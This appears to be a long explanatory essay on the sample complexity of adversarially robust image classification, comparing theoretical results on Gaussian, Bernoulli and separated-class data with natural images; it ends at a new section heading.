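# Does the extra data needed for adversarial robustness on Gaussian data carry over to natural images?

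## The question and the quantities it compares

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Most are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and are usually accurate on new pictures. But someone who knows the network can make it misclassify a picture by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. This is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input chosen to make a classifier err.

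Networks that withstand these changes are much harder to train than networks that are merely accurate, and one possible reason is a shortage of training examples. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial setting called the Gaussian model, in which two classes have opposite mean vectors and equal spherical Gaussian noise. They proved that in this model, a classifier that resists small worst-case changes can need about √d times as many examples as an ordinary one, where d is the number of input coordinates. Photographs do not follow this model, so the theorem does not establish how much extra data they require. The literature uses "extra" for several quantities, so the term needs a definition before we look at the evidence.

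### Perturbations and budgets

The best-known example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They computed whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's loss, the numerical penalty for a wrong answer. They then moved every value by 0.007 in the direction that increased the loss, which is about the smallest change an 8-bit image can record. The network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to *Adversarial Examples* (2018), though the two pictures look the same to a human.

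Small changes to each coordinate of an input can add up to a large change in a classifier's score when there are many coordinates. In a linear classifier with n weights of average magnitude m, an attacker who moves every coordinate by ε in the worst direction shifts the score by εmn. This shift grows with n, even though no coordinate moves by more than ε. Random noise of the same size shifts the score much less because its contributions mostly cancel.

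The number 0.007 is an ℓ∞ budget, written ε, which is the most that any single coordinate or pixel may change. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8/255 lets each pixel change by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps. An attacker could instead be limited by the Euclidean length of the whole change or restricted to small rotations, but the Gaussian theorem and most image experiments use ℓ∞.

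What counts as a small budget depends on the pictures. Four image sets recur in this literature:

- MNIST holds 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels in grey (d = 784), and its usual budget is 0.3, which is less extravagant than it sounds because nearly every pixel is close to pure black or pure white.
- SVHN holds more than 600,000 training images of digits from house numbers, 32 by 32 pixels in colour (d = 3,072), with budgets that run up to 8/255 in work such as *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024).
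- CIFAR-10 holds 50,000 training and 10,000 test pictures of ten kinds of object, also 32 by 32 in colour (d = 3,072), with a usual budget of 8/255.
- ImageNet, in its common version with 1,000 classes, holds about 1.28 million training photographs, typically 224 by 224 pixels in colour (d = 150,528), with a usual budget of 4/255.

Not everyone accepts these conventional budgets. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is unrealistically large because even simple detectors can spot the altered images. It also argues that results on such small images do not carry over well to larger ones.

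### Two kinds of error

Let f be a classifier, x an input and y its true class. The standard error is the share of fresh, unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong:

standard error = P[ f(x) ≠ y ]

The robust error is the share of fresh inputs for which some allowed perturbation makes the classifier wrong:

robust error = P[ some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε has f(x′) ≠ y ]

Standard and robust accuracy are each one minus the corresponding error. The robust error cannot be lower than the standard error, because the allowed perturbations include leaving the input unchanged, but it can be far higher. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell threes from sevens in MNIST. It misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered images, and 99% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.25. In *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of robust networks, an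 ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network has 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.0% under attacks limited in Euclidean length.

The usual remedy is adversarial training, which means training on inputs perturbed to raise the model's current loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a single optimisation problem over the network's parameters θ:

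min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here L is the loss and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum finds the allowed change δ that most raises the current network's loss, and the outer minimum trains the network to reduce that worst-case loss. Projected gradient descent is the standard way to approximate the inner maximum. It takes several small steps that raise the loss, and after each step it moves any pixel outside the allowed range back to the edge of that range.

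We can calculate the worst perturbation exactly for a linear classifier, but for a deep network we can only search for it, and a failed search does not prove that no harmful perturbation exists. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, and a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks, three that follow gradients and one that searches at random. It counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 published networks. The drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them, and one MNIST defence fell from 64.25% to zero. Robust accuracies from before 2020 should therefore be treated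 with some caution.

### Counting examples

Sample complexity is the number of training examples that the best possible learner needs to reach a stated error. A learner here is any procedure that takes in n labelled examples and returns a classifier, with no limit on computing time. Schmidt and colleagues state their lower bound in these terms, so it applies to every training method in the Gaussian model.

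For one fixed distribution, the sample complexity is zero, because a learner that always returns the right classifier, whatever the examples, needs no examples. Theorists avoid this by requiring the learner to succeed across a whole family of distributions. Schmidt and colleagues draw the mean vector at random, so the learner has to estimate it from the data. Photographs have no such predefined family. The design of a convolutional network, the standard kind for images, builds in some knowledge about pictures, and a learner with more built-in knowledge would need fewer examples. The sample complexity of images therefore depends on how much knowledge is built into the learner.

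Write S(β) for the number of examples needed for a standard error of β, and R(β, ε) for the number needed for a robust error of β under budget ε. The sample complexity ratio at equal targets is

R(β, ε) / S(β)

This ratio is never below one. A classifier with robust error β has a standard error of at most β, so a sample large enough for the robust task is also large enough for the standard one.

Experiments give only upper bounds on R and S, because they train particular networks on training sets of various sizes and record how many examples those networks needed. The ratio of these bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true ratio. It will be too large if adversarial training exceeds its minimum data requirement by a larger factor than ordinary training does, and too small if the reverse is true.

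### Three quantities called "the gap"

In papers on this subject, "the gap" between robust and standard learning may mean the ratio just defined or the difference between standard and robust accuracy at one training set size. It may also mean the robust generalization gap, which is robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on the test set. The made-up figures below show how much these three quantities can differ.

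| | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples needed for 90% standard accuracy | 200 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Examples needed for 90% robust accuracy | 10,000 | 20,000 | 44,000 |
| **Sample complexity ratio** | **50** | **2** | **1.1** |
| Standard test accuracy with 10,000 examples | 91% | 90% | 60% |
| Robust test accuracy with 10,000 examples | 90% | 55% | 59% |
| **Difference in accuracy** | **1 point** | **35 points** | **1 point** |
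| Robust training accuracy with 10,000 examples | 91% | 57% | 100% |
| **Robust generalization gap** | **1 point** | **2 points** | **41 points** |

In task A, robustness requires fifty times as much data, but an experimenter who tested only networks trained on 10,000 examples would see almost no gap between standard and robust accuracy, because robust accuracy has caught up by then. In task B, the gap is wide, but doubling the data once removes it. In task C, the network has memorised a training set that is too small, so it does badly on fresh inputs with or without an attacker, and robustness itself requires almost no extra data.

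The table also gives a reason to prefer a ratio to a difference. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how data affect robustness, defines the "sample complexity gap" as the difference between the two numbers of examples. By that measure tasks A and B look alike, at 9,800 and 10,000 extra examples, although the requirement grows fiftyfold in A and doubles in B.

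In real networks too, robust accuracy can remain far below standard accuracy even when the robust generalization gap is small. Both differences were large in the CIFAR-10 network that Schmidt and colleagues use to introduce their problem. It fitted its training set almost perfectly even under attack, but on the test set it reached only 47% robust accuracy, against about 87% standard accuracy. Robust accuracy was therefore about 40 points below standard accuracy, and the robust generalization gap was about 50 points. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a CIFAR-10 network with 85.92% standard accuracy and 54.56% accuracy under AutoAttack, a difference of 31 points, but a robust generalization gap of only 2.86 points. Luo and colleagues measured that gap with a weaker attack, ten steps of projected gradient descent, and their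 figures imply that the network withstands it on only about 65% of its training images.

The robust generalization gap also depends heavily on the training procedure. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that overfitting to the training set greatly harms robust test performance on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes) and ImageNet, and that no other single remedy they tried improved much on stopping early. Because the gap changes with the stopping time, it reflects the training run at least as much as the data. The gap can be a symptom of too few examples, but it can't be used to calculate the sample complexity ratio.

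### Targets that no classifier can reach

The ratio has its own weakness, which is that it can be infinite for reasons unrelated to data. Suppose each image is a single pixel, with brightness 0.4 in one class and 0.6 in the other. A learner that sees one example of each class and puts its threshold halfway between them makes no errors. Under an attack budget of 0.05 the same threshold still makes none, so the ratio is one. Under a budget of 0.1 the attacker can move every image to exactly 0.5. Any label the classifier gives to 0.5 is wrong for one of the classes, so the robust error cannot fall below 50% however many examples the learner has, and the ratio for a 1% target is infinite. Schmidt and colleagues call such gaps trivial and set them aside.

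Milder versions of this problem are harder to spot. If the lowest achievable robust error on a task is 12%, a target of 10% makes the ratio infinite, and a target of 13% may make it very large merely because the target is so close to the limit. One could instead set each target a fixed distance above its own limit, say two points above the best possible standard error and two above the best possible robust error. This keeps the ratio finite, but it compares unequal targets and requires knowing both limits. The Gaussian model avoids the problem because enough examples provably bring the robust error down to 1% when the budget is a small enough constant. For photographs, one has to estimate the limit. People still recognise the altered pictures easily, which is some reason to think that a good robust classifier exists at the usual budgets, but it doesn't establish the lowest achievable error.

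### Three separate claims

To ask whether the Gaussian result carries over to images is to ask about at least three different claims.

The weakest claim is that natural images also require some extra data for robustness. The ratio of robust to standard sample size cannot fall below one when the target errors are equal, so this claim is informative only if it means that the ratio is clearly above one at a robust error some classifier can reach.

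A stronger claim is that the ratio grows in proportion to √d, where d is the pixel dimension, as it does in the Gaussian model. √d is about 28 for MNIST, 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet. These values indicate only a rough scale, because the theorem leaves its constants unspecified and the data requirement also depends on the perturbation budget. The ratio's growth is easier to test than its absolute size. From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, d rises 49-fold, so the ratio should rise sevenfold if all else is equal. However, the usual budget for ImageNet is half that for CIFAR-10.

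The source of the extra coordinates also matters. Copying each pixel of a picture into a block of four quadruples d. But a classifier can average each block to recover the original picture with no coordinate off by more than ε, and an attacker can change all four copies together, so the task is exactly as hard as before and the ratio stays the same. In the Gaussian model, each new coordinate has its own noise and its own unknown mean. Whether the added pixels of a sharper photograph are more like these new coordinates or like copies depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, which is the number of independent directions in which the data vary.

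The strongest claim is that images have a larger gap than the Gaussian model. This might mean a higher ratio at the same dimension d, or a ratio that grows faster than √d. Schmidt and colleagues left open whether any distribution with a reachable robust target has a larger gap than theirs.

Evidence for one of these claims need not support the others. If the ratio were 1,000 at every resolution, it would be far above √d for CIFAR-10 but would not grow with dimension. If it were 5 on CIFAR-10 and 35 on ImageNet at the same budget, it would grow exactly in proportion to √d but be less than a tenth of √d on both.

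## The proof for two Gaussian classes

In the Gaussian model, every example is a list of d numbers that belongs to one of two classes, +1 or −1. The model has a mean vector θ, which the learner does not know. A fair coin toss picks the class y, and the example is then

x = yθ + σh

where the entries of h are independent standard normal random numbers and σ sets the amount of noise.

Schmidt and colleagues set the length of θ to about √d, so a typical coordinate of the mean has size 1. They let σ grow in proportion to d^(1/4), which is 7.4 at the dimension of CIFAR-10 and 19.7 at that of ImageNet. A single coordinate is then almost useless. With σ at 4.9, someone who knew θ exactly but saw only one coordinate would guess the class correctly about 58% of the time. All the coordinates together are far more informative because their noise mostly cancels.

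The budget ε has the same units as θ, so ε = 0.25 lets an attacker move each coordinate by a quarter of its typical class mean. A pixel budget such as 8/255 can't simply replace ε in these formulas because pixel values have a different scale.

### Learning from one example

Their Theorem 4 shows that in ordinary learning, a single labelled example almost always suffices for a standard error of 1% or less if σ is at most a small enough constant times d^(1/4). The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights w of a linear classifier, which predicts the sign of w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d.

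The classifier learned from one example works even though the noise in each weight is several times larger than the signal, which has size 1. The part of the weights that comes from θ agrees with the mean of a fresh example in every coordinate, so it adds about d to the score of the correct class. The noise adds d random terms of size about σ², which largely cancel and total about σ²√d. The classifier is accurate when d is a few times larger than σ²√d, so σ² must be a modest fraction of √d. The largest σ at which one example is enough is therefore roughly proportional to d^(1/4).

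### Learning under attack

An attacker's changes add up instead of cancelling, so they can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. After training on one example, the average absolute weight is about 0.8σ, so the attacker can lower the score by about 0.8εσd. This exceeds the useful signal, d, once ε is above 1.25/σ. Because σ grows with d, this threshold falls as d increases.

More examples help because averaging n of them reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n without changing the part from θ. To keep the attacker's total below d, the average absolute weight has to be below 1/ε. For small ε, this takes roughly 0.64ε²σ² examples, which is a constant times ε²√d because σ² is proportional to √d.

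Theorem 5 makes this rigorous for the averaging learner, again with σ at most a small constant times d^(1/4). It has two cases:

- If ε is at most d^(−1/4)/4, one example is enough for a robust error of 1%, so there is no gap. This threshold is 0.034 at d = 3,072 and 0.013 at d = 150,528.
- If ε lies between that threshold and 1/4, a constant times ε²√d examples are enough.

Theorem 6 gives the converse, for σ equal to a constant times d^(1/4) and a mean vector drawn at random. Any learner with fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is practically a coin toss. Together the two theorems bracket the number of examples n that robust learning needs:

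c·ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c′·ε²√d

The constants c and c′ do not depend on d or ε. The natural logarithm, log d, is about 8 for CIFAR-10 images and 12 for ImageNet images. Ordinary learning needs one example whatever the dimension, so for a fixed ε the sample complexity ratio grows like √d, up to a logarithmic factor.

### Why the lower bound applies to every learner

Averaging might just be a poor method, so the lower bound needs a different argument. Schmidt and colleagues draw each coordinate of θ from a standard normal distribution, which gives θ a length close to √d. The learner can use this distribution but isn't given the value of θ drawn from it.

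Multiplying each training example by its label turns the training set into n noisy copies of θ. Given these copies, some values of θ are more plausible than others, and the distribution that describes this is called the posterior. Here the posterior is a round normal distribution centred on

m = n/(n + σ²) × (the average of the n copies)

When n is much smaller than σ², the first factor is tiny and m is close to zero in every coordinate. The copies are so noisy that the best estimate of θ stays close to its starting value of zero.

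The proof then fixes the training set and averages over the values of θ that might have produced it, rather than fixing θ and averaging over the training sets it might produce. Both orders give the same overall expected error. The classifier depends only on the training set, so it is now fixed too. It divides space into a region labelled +1 and a region labelled −1. As θ varies over its posterior, a fresh positive example follows a normal distribution centred on m, and a fresh negative one follows the same distribution centred on −m.

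If no coordinate of m exceeds ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract m from every positive example and add m to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero. If a share q of that distribution lies in the −1 region, the classifier mislabels a share q of the positives and 1 − q of the negatives, so its average error across the two classes is one half, however the regions are chosen.

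The attacker's shift removes the part of the difference between the classes that a learner can estimate from n examples, which is small when n is small. The shift cannot remove the full difference, because ε = 0.25 and a typical coordinate of θ has size 1.

It remains to find how often m fits inside the budget. Averaged over training sets, each coordinate of m is normal with variance n/(n + σ²). This gives Theorem 11, the core of the result:

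expected robust error ≥ ½ · P[ √(n/(n + σ²)) · max|vᵢ| ≤ ε ]

where v₁, …, v_d are independent standard normal numbers. The largest of them in absolute value is below 2√(2 log d) with probability at least 1 − 1/d. The bound is therefore close to one half whenever

n ≤ ε²σ² / (8 log d)

and setting σ² to a constant times √d turns this into Theorem 6.

The proof requires only a weak attacker, because one shift per class works on every fresh example and against every learner. The attacker can compute m from the training set without seeing the classifier. Schmidt and colleagues connect this with the observation that adversarial examples made for one neural network often fool another. They add that the same bound holds if the attacker shifts the class means by m instead of perturbing individual examples.

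The general bound ε²σ²/(8 log d) contains d only inside a logarithm. The √d comes from the noise variance σ², which the model makes proportional to √d. If new coordinates were only as noisy as the old ones, the number of examples needed for robustness would not grow with d. So the √d law should carry over to images, or any other data, only if each coordinate gets noisier as the dimension rises.

### A worked example

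The theorems' constants are unspecified or very loose, so the calculation below uses specific numbers. It is new and does not come from Schmidt and colleagues. Every entry of θ is +1 or −1, ε is 0.25, and σ² is √d/2.33, which makes the noise σ 4.88 at d = 3,072 and 12.9 at d = 150,528. One training example then gives a standard classification error of about 1%, because a standard normal number falls below −2.33 about 1% of the time.

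For the classifier that averages n examples, write s = σ/√n for the noise left in each weight. When d is large, sums over coordinates stay close to their averages, and the robust error is very nearly Φ(−z), with

z = √d · (1 − ε·E|1 + sg|) / (σ√(1 + s²))

Here g is a standard normal random variable, E|1 + sg| is the average absolute weight, and Φ(−z) is the probability that g falls below −z. Setting ε to zero gives the standard error.

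| Examples | Standard error, d = 3,072 | Robust error, d = 3,072 | Standard error, d = 150,528 | Robust error, d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 49% | 1.0% | 99.99% |
| 2 | 0.08% | 18% | 0.05% | 99.7% |
| 5 | under 0.001% | 0.7% | under 0.001% | 81% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 0.005% | under 0.001% | 12% |
| 14 | under 0.001% | under 0.005% | under 0.001% | 0.9% |

At the larger size, d = 150,528, a classifier trained on one example gets 99% of ordinary inputs right and almost no attacked ones. Ordinarily trained image networks behave similarly, but here the classifier is linear and the data are very simple. A few more examples are enough to fix the problem. Robust error first falls below 1% at 5 examples for d = 3,072 and at 14 for d = 150,528. With one fewer example, it is about 2% in both cases. With unlimited data, robust error at d = 3,072 would be about 10⁻¹⁷, far below the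 1% target.

The sample complexity ratio in this example is about 5 at the dimension of CIFAR-10 and 14 at that of ImageNet, whereas √d is 55 and 388. The ratio grows only 2.8-fold between the two sizes, while √d grows sevenfold. For very large d the requirement approaches √d/56, so it does eventually grow as √d, but with a small constant. At practical sizes the learner also needs extra margin for the noise in the fresh example, and this part of the requirement matters less as d rises. Halving ε to 0.125 at the larger size, to reflect the smaller perturbations usually allowed on ImageNet, cuts the requirement from 14 examples to 6, barely more than the 5 needed at the smaller size.

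The lower bound is much weaker than these figures. With the noise and budget of the example, Theorem 11 guarantees a robust error of at least 1% only when n is below 0.14 at d = 3,072 and below 0.59 at d = 150,528. At these dimensions, it therefore only rules out learning from zero examples. It would rule out learning from one example only if d exceeded half a million.

The explicit constants in the proofs are even looser. The published upper bound is 64ε²√d examples, valid for σ up to d^(1/4)/32. At d = 3,072 and ε = 0.25, the upper bound is 222 examples and the corresponding lower bound is about 0.00005 of an example, while the formula above shows that one example is plenty. Schmidt and colleagues call their lower bound nearly tight, which is fair for how the requirement grows with d, but the bound does not show that a task of dimension d needs √d times as much data.

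The lower bound is weak in large part because Theorem 11 counts an attack only if it makes the two classes identical, and ignores attacks that only make them hard to tell apart. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) removes this simplification and gives the exact expected robust error of the best possible learner when θ is random. For the noise and attack budget in the example, its formula gives a robust error of 25% after one training example at d = 3,072 and 49% at d = 150,528. The best learner reaches 1% with 4 training examples at the smaller dimension and 9 at the larger. These numbers are slightly lower than 5 and 14, partly because a random mean has some unusually large coordinates that the attacker cannot erase. The best learner relies on those and ignores the small ones. At these sizes, every learner therefore needs more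 data for robustness, but less than ten times as much.

The ratio of the robust requirement to the standard one also depends on the noise. At d = 150,528, halving σ² lowers the robust requirement from 14 examples to 6, while the standard requirement cannot fall below one. Doubling σ² raises the robust requirement to about 35 and the standard requirement to about 4, so the ratio drops to 9. It drops because the standard requirement, once above one example, grows with the square of σ², while the robust requirement grows only in proportion to σ² when d is large. For this dimension and the same 1% target, the ratio is therefore largest near the noise level that Schmidt and colleagues chose.

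### Rates near the best achievable error

All of this concerns a fixed target of 1%, which a learner can reach with far fewer examples than coordinates. In *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) studied the case where n is large and the classifier is already close to the best one. They measured the excess robust error, which is the robust error minus the lowest that any classifier could achieve with full knowledge of the distribution, so the target depends on the task. Their results cover any mean, any pattern of correlated noise, and attacks measured by ℓ∞, by Euclidean length or in many other ways.

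Statisticians measure the difficulty of ordinary Gaussian classification by a signal-to-noise ratio, the distance between the two class means in units of the noise. For equal noise in every direction, this is 2‖θ‖/σ, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. Dan and colleagues define an adversarial signal-to-noise ratio r as the same distance after the attacker has moved the two classes as close together as the budget allows. Under an ℓ∞ budget with equal, independent noise, the attacker's best move shifts every coordinate of θ toward zero by ε, and any coordinate smaller than ε in magnitude becomes zero. The lowest achievable robust error is then Φ(−r/2).

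Two tasks with the same ordinary ratio can have very different adversarial ratios. Dan and colleagues take σ = 1 and ε = 6/√d. In one task every coordinate of the mean equals 6/√d, and in the other a single coordinate equals 6 and the rest are zero. The ordinary ratio is 12 in both. In the first task the attacker can cancel the mean, so no classifier does better than chance. In the second, for large d, the attacker can shrink the nonzero coordinate only slightly, and the lowest robust error is about one in a billion.

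Their main result is that the best achievable excess robust error, for the hardest distribution with a given r, behaves like

e^(−r²/8) · d/n

up to factors that matter little when r is large. The excess standard error follows the same formula with the ordinary ratio in place of r. The lower bound again uses a single shift per class. An attacker who always applies the same shift turns the robust task into an ordinary one with closer means, so robust learning is at least as hard as ordinary learning on those closer classes. Dan and colleagues then give an efficient method that does almost as well as this bound permits.

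At equal signal-to-noise ratios, robust and ordinary learning need about the same amount of data, and both requirements grow in proportion to the dimension d. Robust learning needs more data because the attack lowers the ratio, just as moving the classes closer together would. A large dimension does not by itself determine the size of the gap between the two requirements.

The size of the gap depends on how far the attack lowers the ratio. For an attack of Euclidean length ε and noise σ = 1, the formulas imply that robust learning needs about e^(ε‖θ‖ − ε²/2) times as many examples as ordinary learning to reach the same excess error. If ε is no larger than about 1/‖θ‖, this factor stays bounded as the dimension d grows. If ε is of order (log d)/‖θ‖, the factor grows like a power of d. If ε is of order d/‖θ‖ and ‖θ‖ is at least of order √d, it grows exponentially in d. When measured by excess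 error with plentiful data, the gap on Gaussian data can therefore be almost any size, including far larger than √d.

In the worked example, the amount of extra data needed depends heavily on how error is measured. At d = 3,072, the attack reduces each coordinate of the mean from 1 to 0.75. By the formula of Dan and colleagues, robust learning then needs on the order of a trillion times as many examples to reach the same excess error, meaning error above the best achievable. To reach a total error of 1%, it needs 5 times as many. Both figures are correct, but the larger one applies to learners approaching the best achievable errors, about 10⁻¹⁷ with an attacker and 10⁻³⁰ without one, which no experiment could measure. The 1% calculation is more relevant to image classifiers, whose errors are usually measured in whole percentages.

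The two analyses also leave out intermediate sample sizes. The 5 and 14 examples are a tiny fraction of d, while the rates of Dan and colleagues apply when n is large compared with d. CIFAR-10 has about 16 training images per input coordinate and ImageNet about 9, so neither analysis obviously fits them. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022) analysed adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data with n and d growing in proportion, according to *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026).

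Dan and colleagues also found a flaw in the averaging learner that is not visible at the 1% target. With unlimited data, its weights converge to θ, which is the best classifier without an attacker but in general not the best with one. In a simulation with 50 coordinates and ε = 0.1, they set 49 coordinates of the mean to exactly 0.1, so that each was useful without an attacker and useless with one. The averaging learner kept using them, and its robust error levelled off above the optimum. In the hardest of their three settings, a direct calculation puts that level at 37%, compared with a best possible 31%. A method that first subtracts the attacker's best shift from the estimated mean does reach the optimum. An experimenter who tried only the averaging learner on such data might wrongly blame the plateau on a shortage of examples rather than on the method.

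Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, point out that the gap in the rates of Dan and colleagues exists only because the attacker raises the best achievable error. In those rates, the ratio of excess errors is at least of the order of the best robust error divided by the best standard error. If some classifier makes no errors, with or without an attacker, the rates give no reason to expect a gap. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that many real tasks are closer to this case, with well-separated classes, than to two overlapping Gaussian clouds.

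## Simple distributions where the gap vanishes or grows

The √d gap depends on the shape of the Gaussian noise as well as its size. Schmidt and colleagues showed this with a second artificial distribution, the Bernoulli model, where ordinary learning is as easy as in the Gaussian model but robust learning needs no extra data. On some other simple distributions, the gap grows faster than √d.

### Noisy corners of a hypercube

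In the Bernoulli model, each example has d coordinates, all +1 or −1. Class +1 has an unknown vector θ of this form, and class −1 has −θ. An example of class y is yθ with each coordinate's sign flipped with probability 1/2 − τ. When τ is small, a single coordinate gives little information about the class. Schmidt and colleagues chose this model because MNIST images are also nearly binary.

One labelled example again suffices for a standard error of 1%, provided τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4). As before, the learner's weights are this example multiplied by its label. A fresh example of the same class agrees with the training example in slightly more than half of the coordinates. This surplus adds 4τ²d to the score on average, while chance agreements and disagreements shift the score randomly by about √d. The calculation is the same as for Gaussian data, with 1/(2τ) in place of the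 noise σ.

For linear classifiers, robustness is also about as expensive as in the Gaussian model. An attacker lowers the score by ε for each unit of absolute weight, while even weights that match θ perfectly earn only 2τ per unit on average. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no linear classifier has a small robust error once ε exceeds 3τ. For smaller budgets, and any γ between 0 and 1/2, they show that a linear learner has an expected robust error of at least 1/2 − γ when

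n ≤ c·ε²γ²d / log(d/γ)

This bound contains d where the Gaussian bound contains √d, but ε can be at most about τ, which is of order d^(−1/4), so the requirement is again of order √d/log d.

Thresholding the input before applying the linear classifier removes the need for extra data. This nonlinear step replaces each coordinate with +1 if it is zero or more and with −1 otherwise. An attacker with ε below 1 can't push a coordinate across zero, so the step recovers the original example. The robust error then equals the standard error, and one training example is enough for both, so the sample complexity ratio is one.

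To compare the two kinds of classifier, we choose τ so that one example gives a standard error of about 1%, as in the worked Gaussian example. This makes τ about 0.10 at d = 3,072 and 0.039 at d = 150,528. With ε = τ/2, a linear classifier that averages its training examples needs 5 examples at the smaller size and 14 at the larger, the same as for Gaussian data. Adding thresholding reduces this to one example at both sizes, even if the attacker's budget ε is 0.9.

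The Gaussian lower bound does not carry over to Bernoulli data because its attack shifts every example in a class by the same amount, which is detectable when the data lie on the corners of a cube. For example, the shift might move a coordinate from 1 to 0.95, which still reveals the original sign. Gaussian noise is continuous, so a shifted example looks like any other and the learner can't tell what shift to undo.

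Once ε reaches 1, the attacker can move every coordinate of every example to zero, and no classifier does better than chance. The ratio therefore stays at one until robust classification becomes impossible. On MNIST's scale, where pixels run from 0 to 1, that limit would be 0.5, above the usual attack budget of 0.3. This agrees with Schmidt and colleagues' finding that MNIST networks needed less data when thresholding was built in.

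Xiong and colleagues describe CIFAR-10 and SVHN as closer to a Gaussian mixture than MNIST is. But images that aren't binary aren't necessarily Gaussian. Thresholding works because the possible unperturbed inputs are known in advance, and photographs might have some other regularity that could be used in the same way.

### Separated classes

Bhattacharjee and colleagues study data that a linear classifier can label without error even when an attacker may move each input by up to a distance r. The best standard error and the best robust error are then both zero, so the source of the gap in Dan and colleagues' Gaussian rates is absent.

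Ordinary learning is easy on such data if the margin is wide. The margin is the Euclidean distance from the best separating plane to the nearest data point. Let A be the diameter of the data divided by the margin. A standard method, the maximum-margin classifier, has an expected standard error of at most a constant times A²/n, whatever the dimension. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that for any A above 20 and any learner, some distribution of this kind gives an expected robust error of at least

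c·d/n

For a target error β, ordinary learning therefore needs at most about A²/β examples, and robust learning needs at least about d/β. If A stays fixed as d rises, the ratio of the second number to the first grows at least in proportion to d. The result holds for ℓ∞ budgets, Euclidean budgets and many others.

Their construction uses d parallel line segments, each with negative examples at one end, positive examples at the other and an empty gap between them. The learner does not know exactly where the gaps lie. An ordinary classifier can cut a segment anywhere in its gap. But the attacker can move examples just far enough for the nearest ones of both classes to reach the middle of the gap, so a robust classifier must cut every segment exactly there, and only one plane does this. With n training examples, each segment receives about n/d of them, and the one nearest the gap typically lies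 about d/n of a segment's length from it. The learner misplaces the cut by a similar amount, which leaves a similar share of new examples vulnerable to attack.

Schmidt and colleagues left open in 2018 whether gaps wider than √d exist when a good robust classifier is available. This theorem shows that they do for linear classifiers. It is stated for every learner, but the proof covers only learners that return a linear classifier. That restriction may matter less than in the Bernoulli model, because a nonlinear classifier would also have to cut each segment in the right place.

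The size of the errors is a more serious limitation. The proof places the middle of every gap within about 1/d³ of the middle of its segment. A learner that ignored the data and cut every segment in half would therefore have a robust error of roughly that size, or 3 × 10⁻¹¹ at d = 3,072. This construction can produce the d/n rate only at errors far too small to measure. A distribution with most of its examples close to the gaps might avoid the problem.

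The guaranteed ratio is also smaller than d, because A² is at least 400. Ignoring the unspecified constants, d/A² is at most about 8 for CIFAR-10's dimension and 376 for ImageNet's.

Ordinary linear learning needs about d/β examples on its hardest distributions, so the robust requirement of d/β is not unusually high. The gap arises because a wide margin lets ordinary learning succeed with fewer examples, and the attack removes that margin. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves, for general classes of classifiers, that the two requirements agree up to constant factors when only the worst distributions are compared.

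When the separation is much wider than the attacker's budget, robust learning again needs little data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show this with a simple form of adversarial training. Their algorithm goes through the training examples once and finds the worst allowed change to each under the current weights. If the changed example is misclassified, the algorithm multiplies it by its label and adds the result to the weights. The expected robust error is at most a constant times A_r²/n, where A_r is the diameter divided by the margin after each data point has been expanded to include everything the attacker can reach. This bound has no separate factor of d.

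The extra data needed for robustness then depends on how much of the margin the attacker leaves. When the attacker's budget is Euclidean and the data's diameter is much larger than the margin, a budget of one-tenth of the margin raises the bound by about 23%, one-half raises it fourfold, and nine-tenths raises it a hundredfold. These are ratios of upper bounds, so the true increases may differ.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the bound can again depend on dimension through the margin, because a change of ε in every pixel has a Euclidean length of ε√d. This length is 1.7 for the usual CIFAR-10 budget and 6.1 for the usual ImageNet budget. A Euclidean margin well above these lengths would be enough for the favourable bound. Measured distances between image classes are relevant but don't establish such a margin, since two classes can be far apart without any plane separating them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues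 extend the upper bound to kernel classifiers, which are linear in a transformed space, and leave the matching lower bound open.

### Attackers who flip bits

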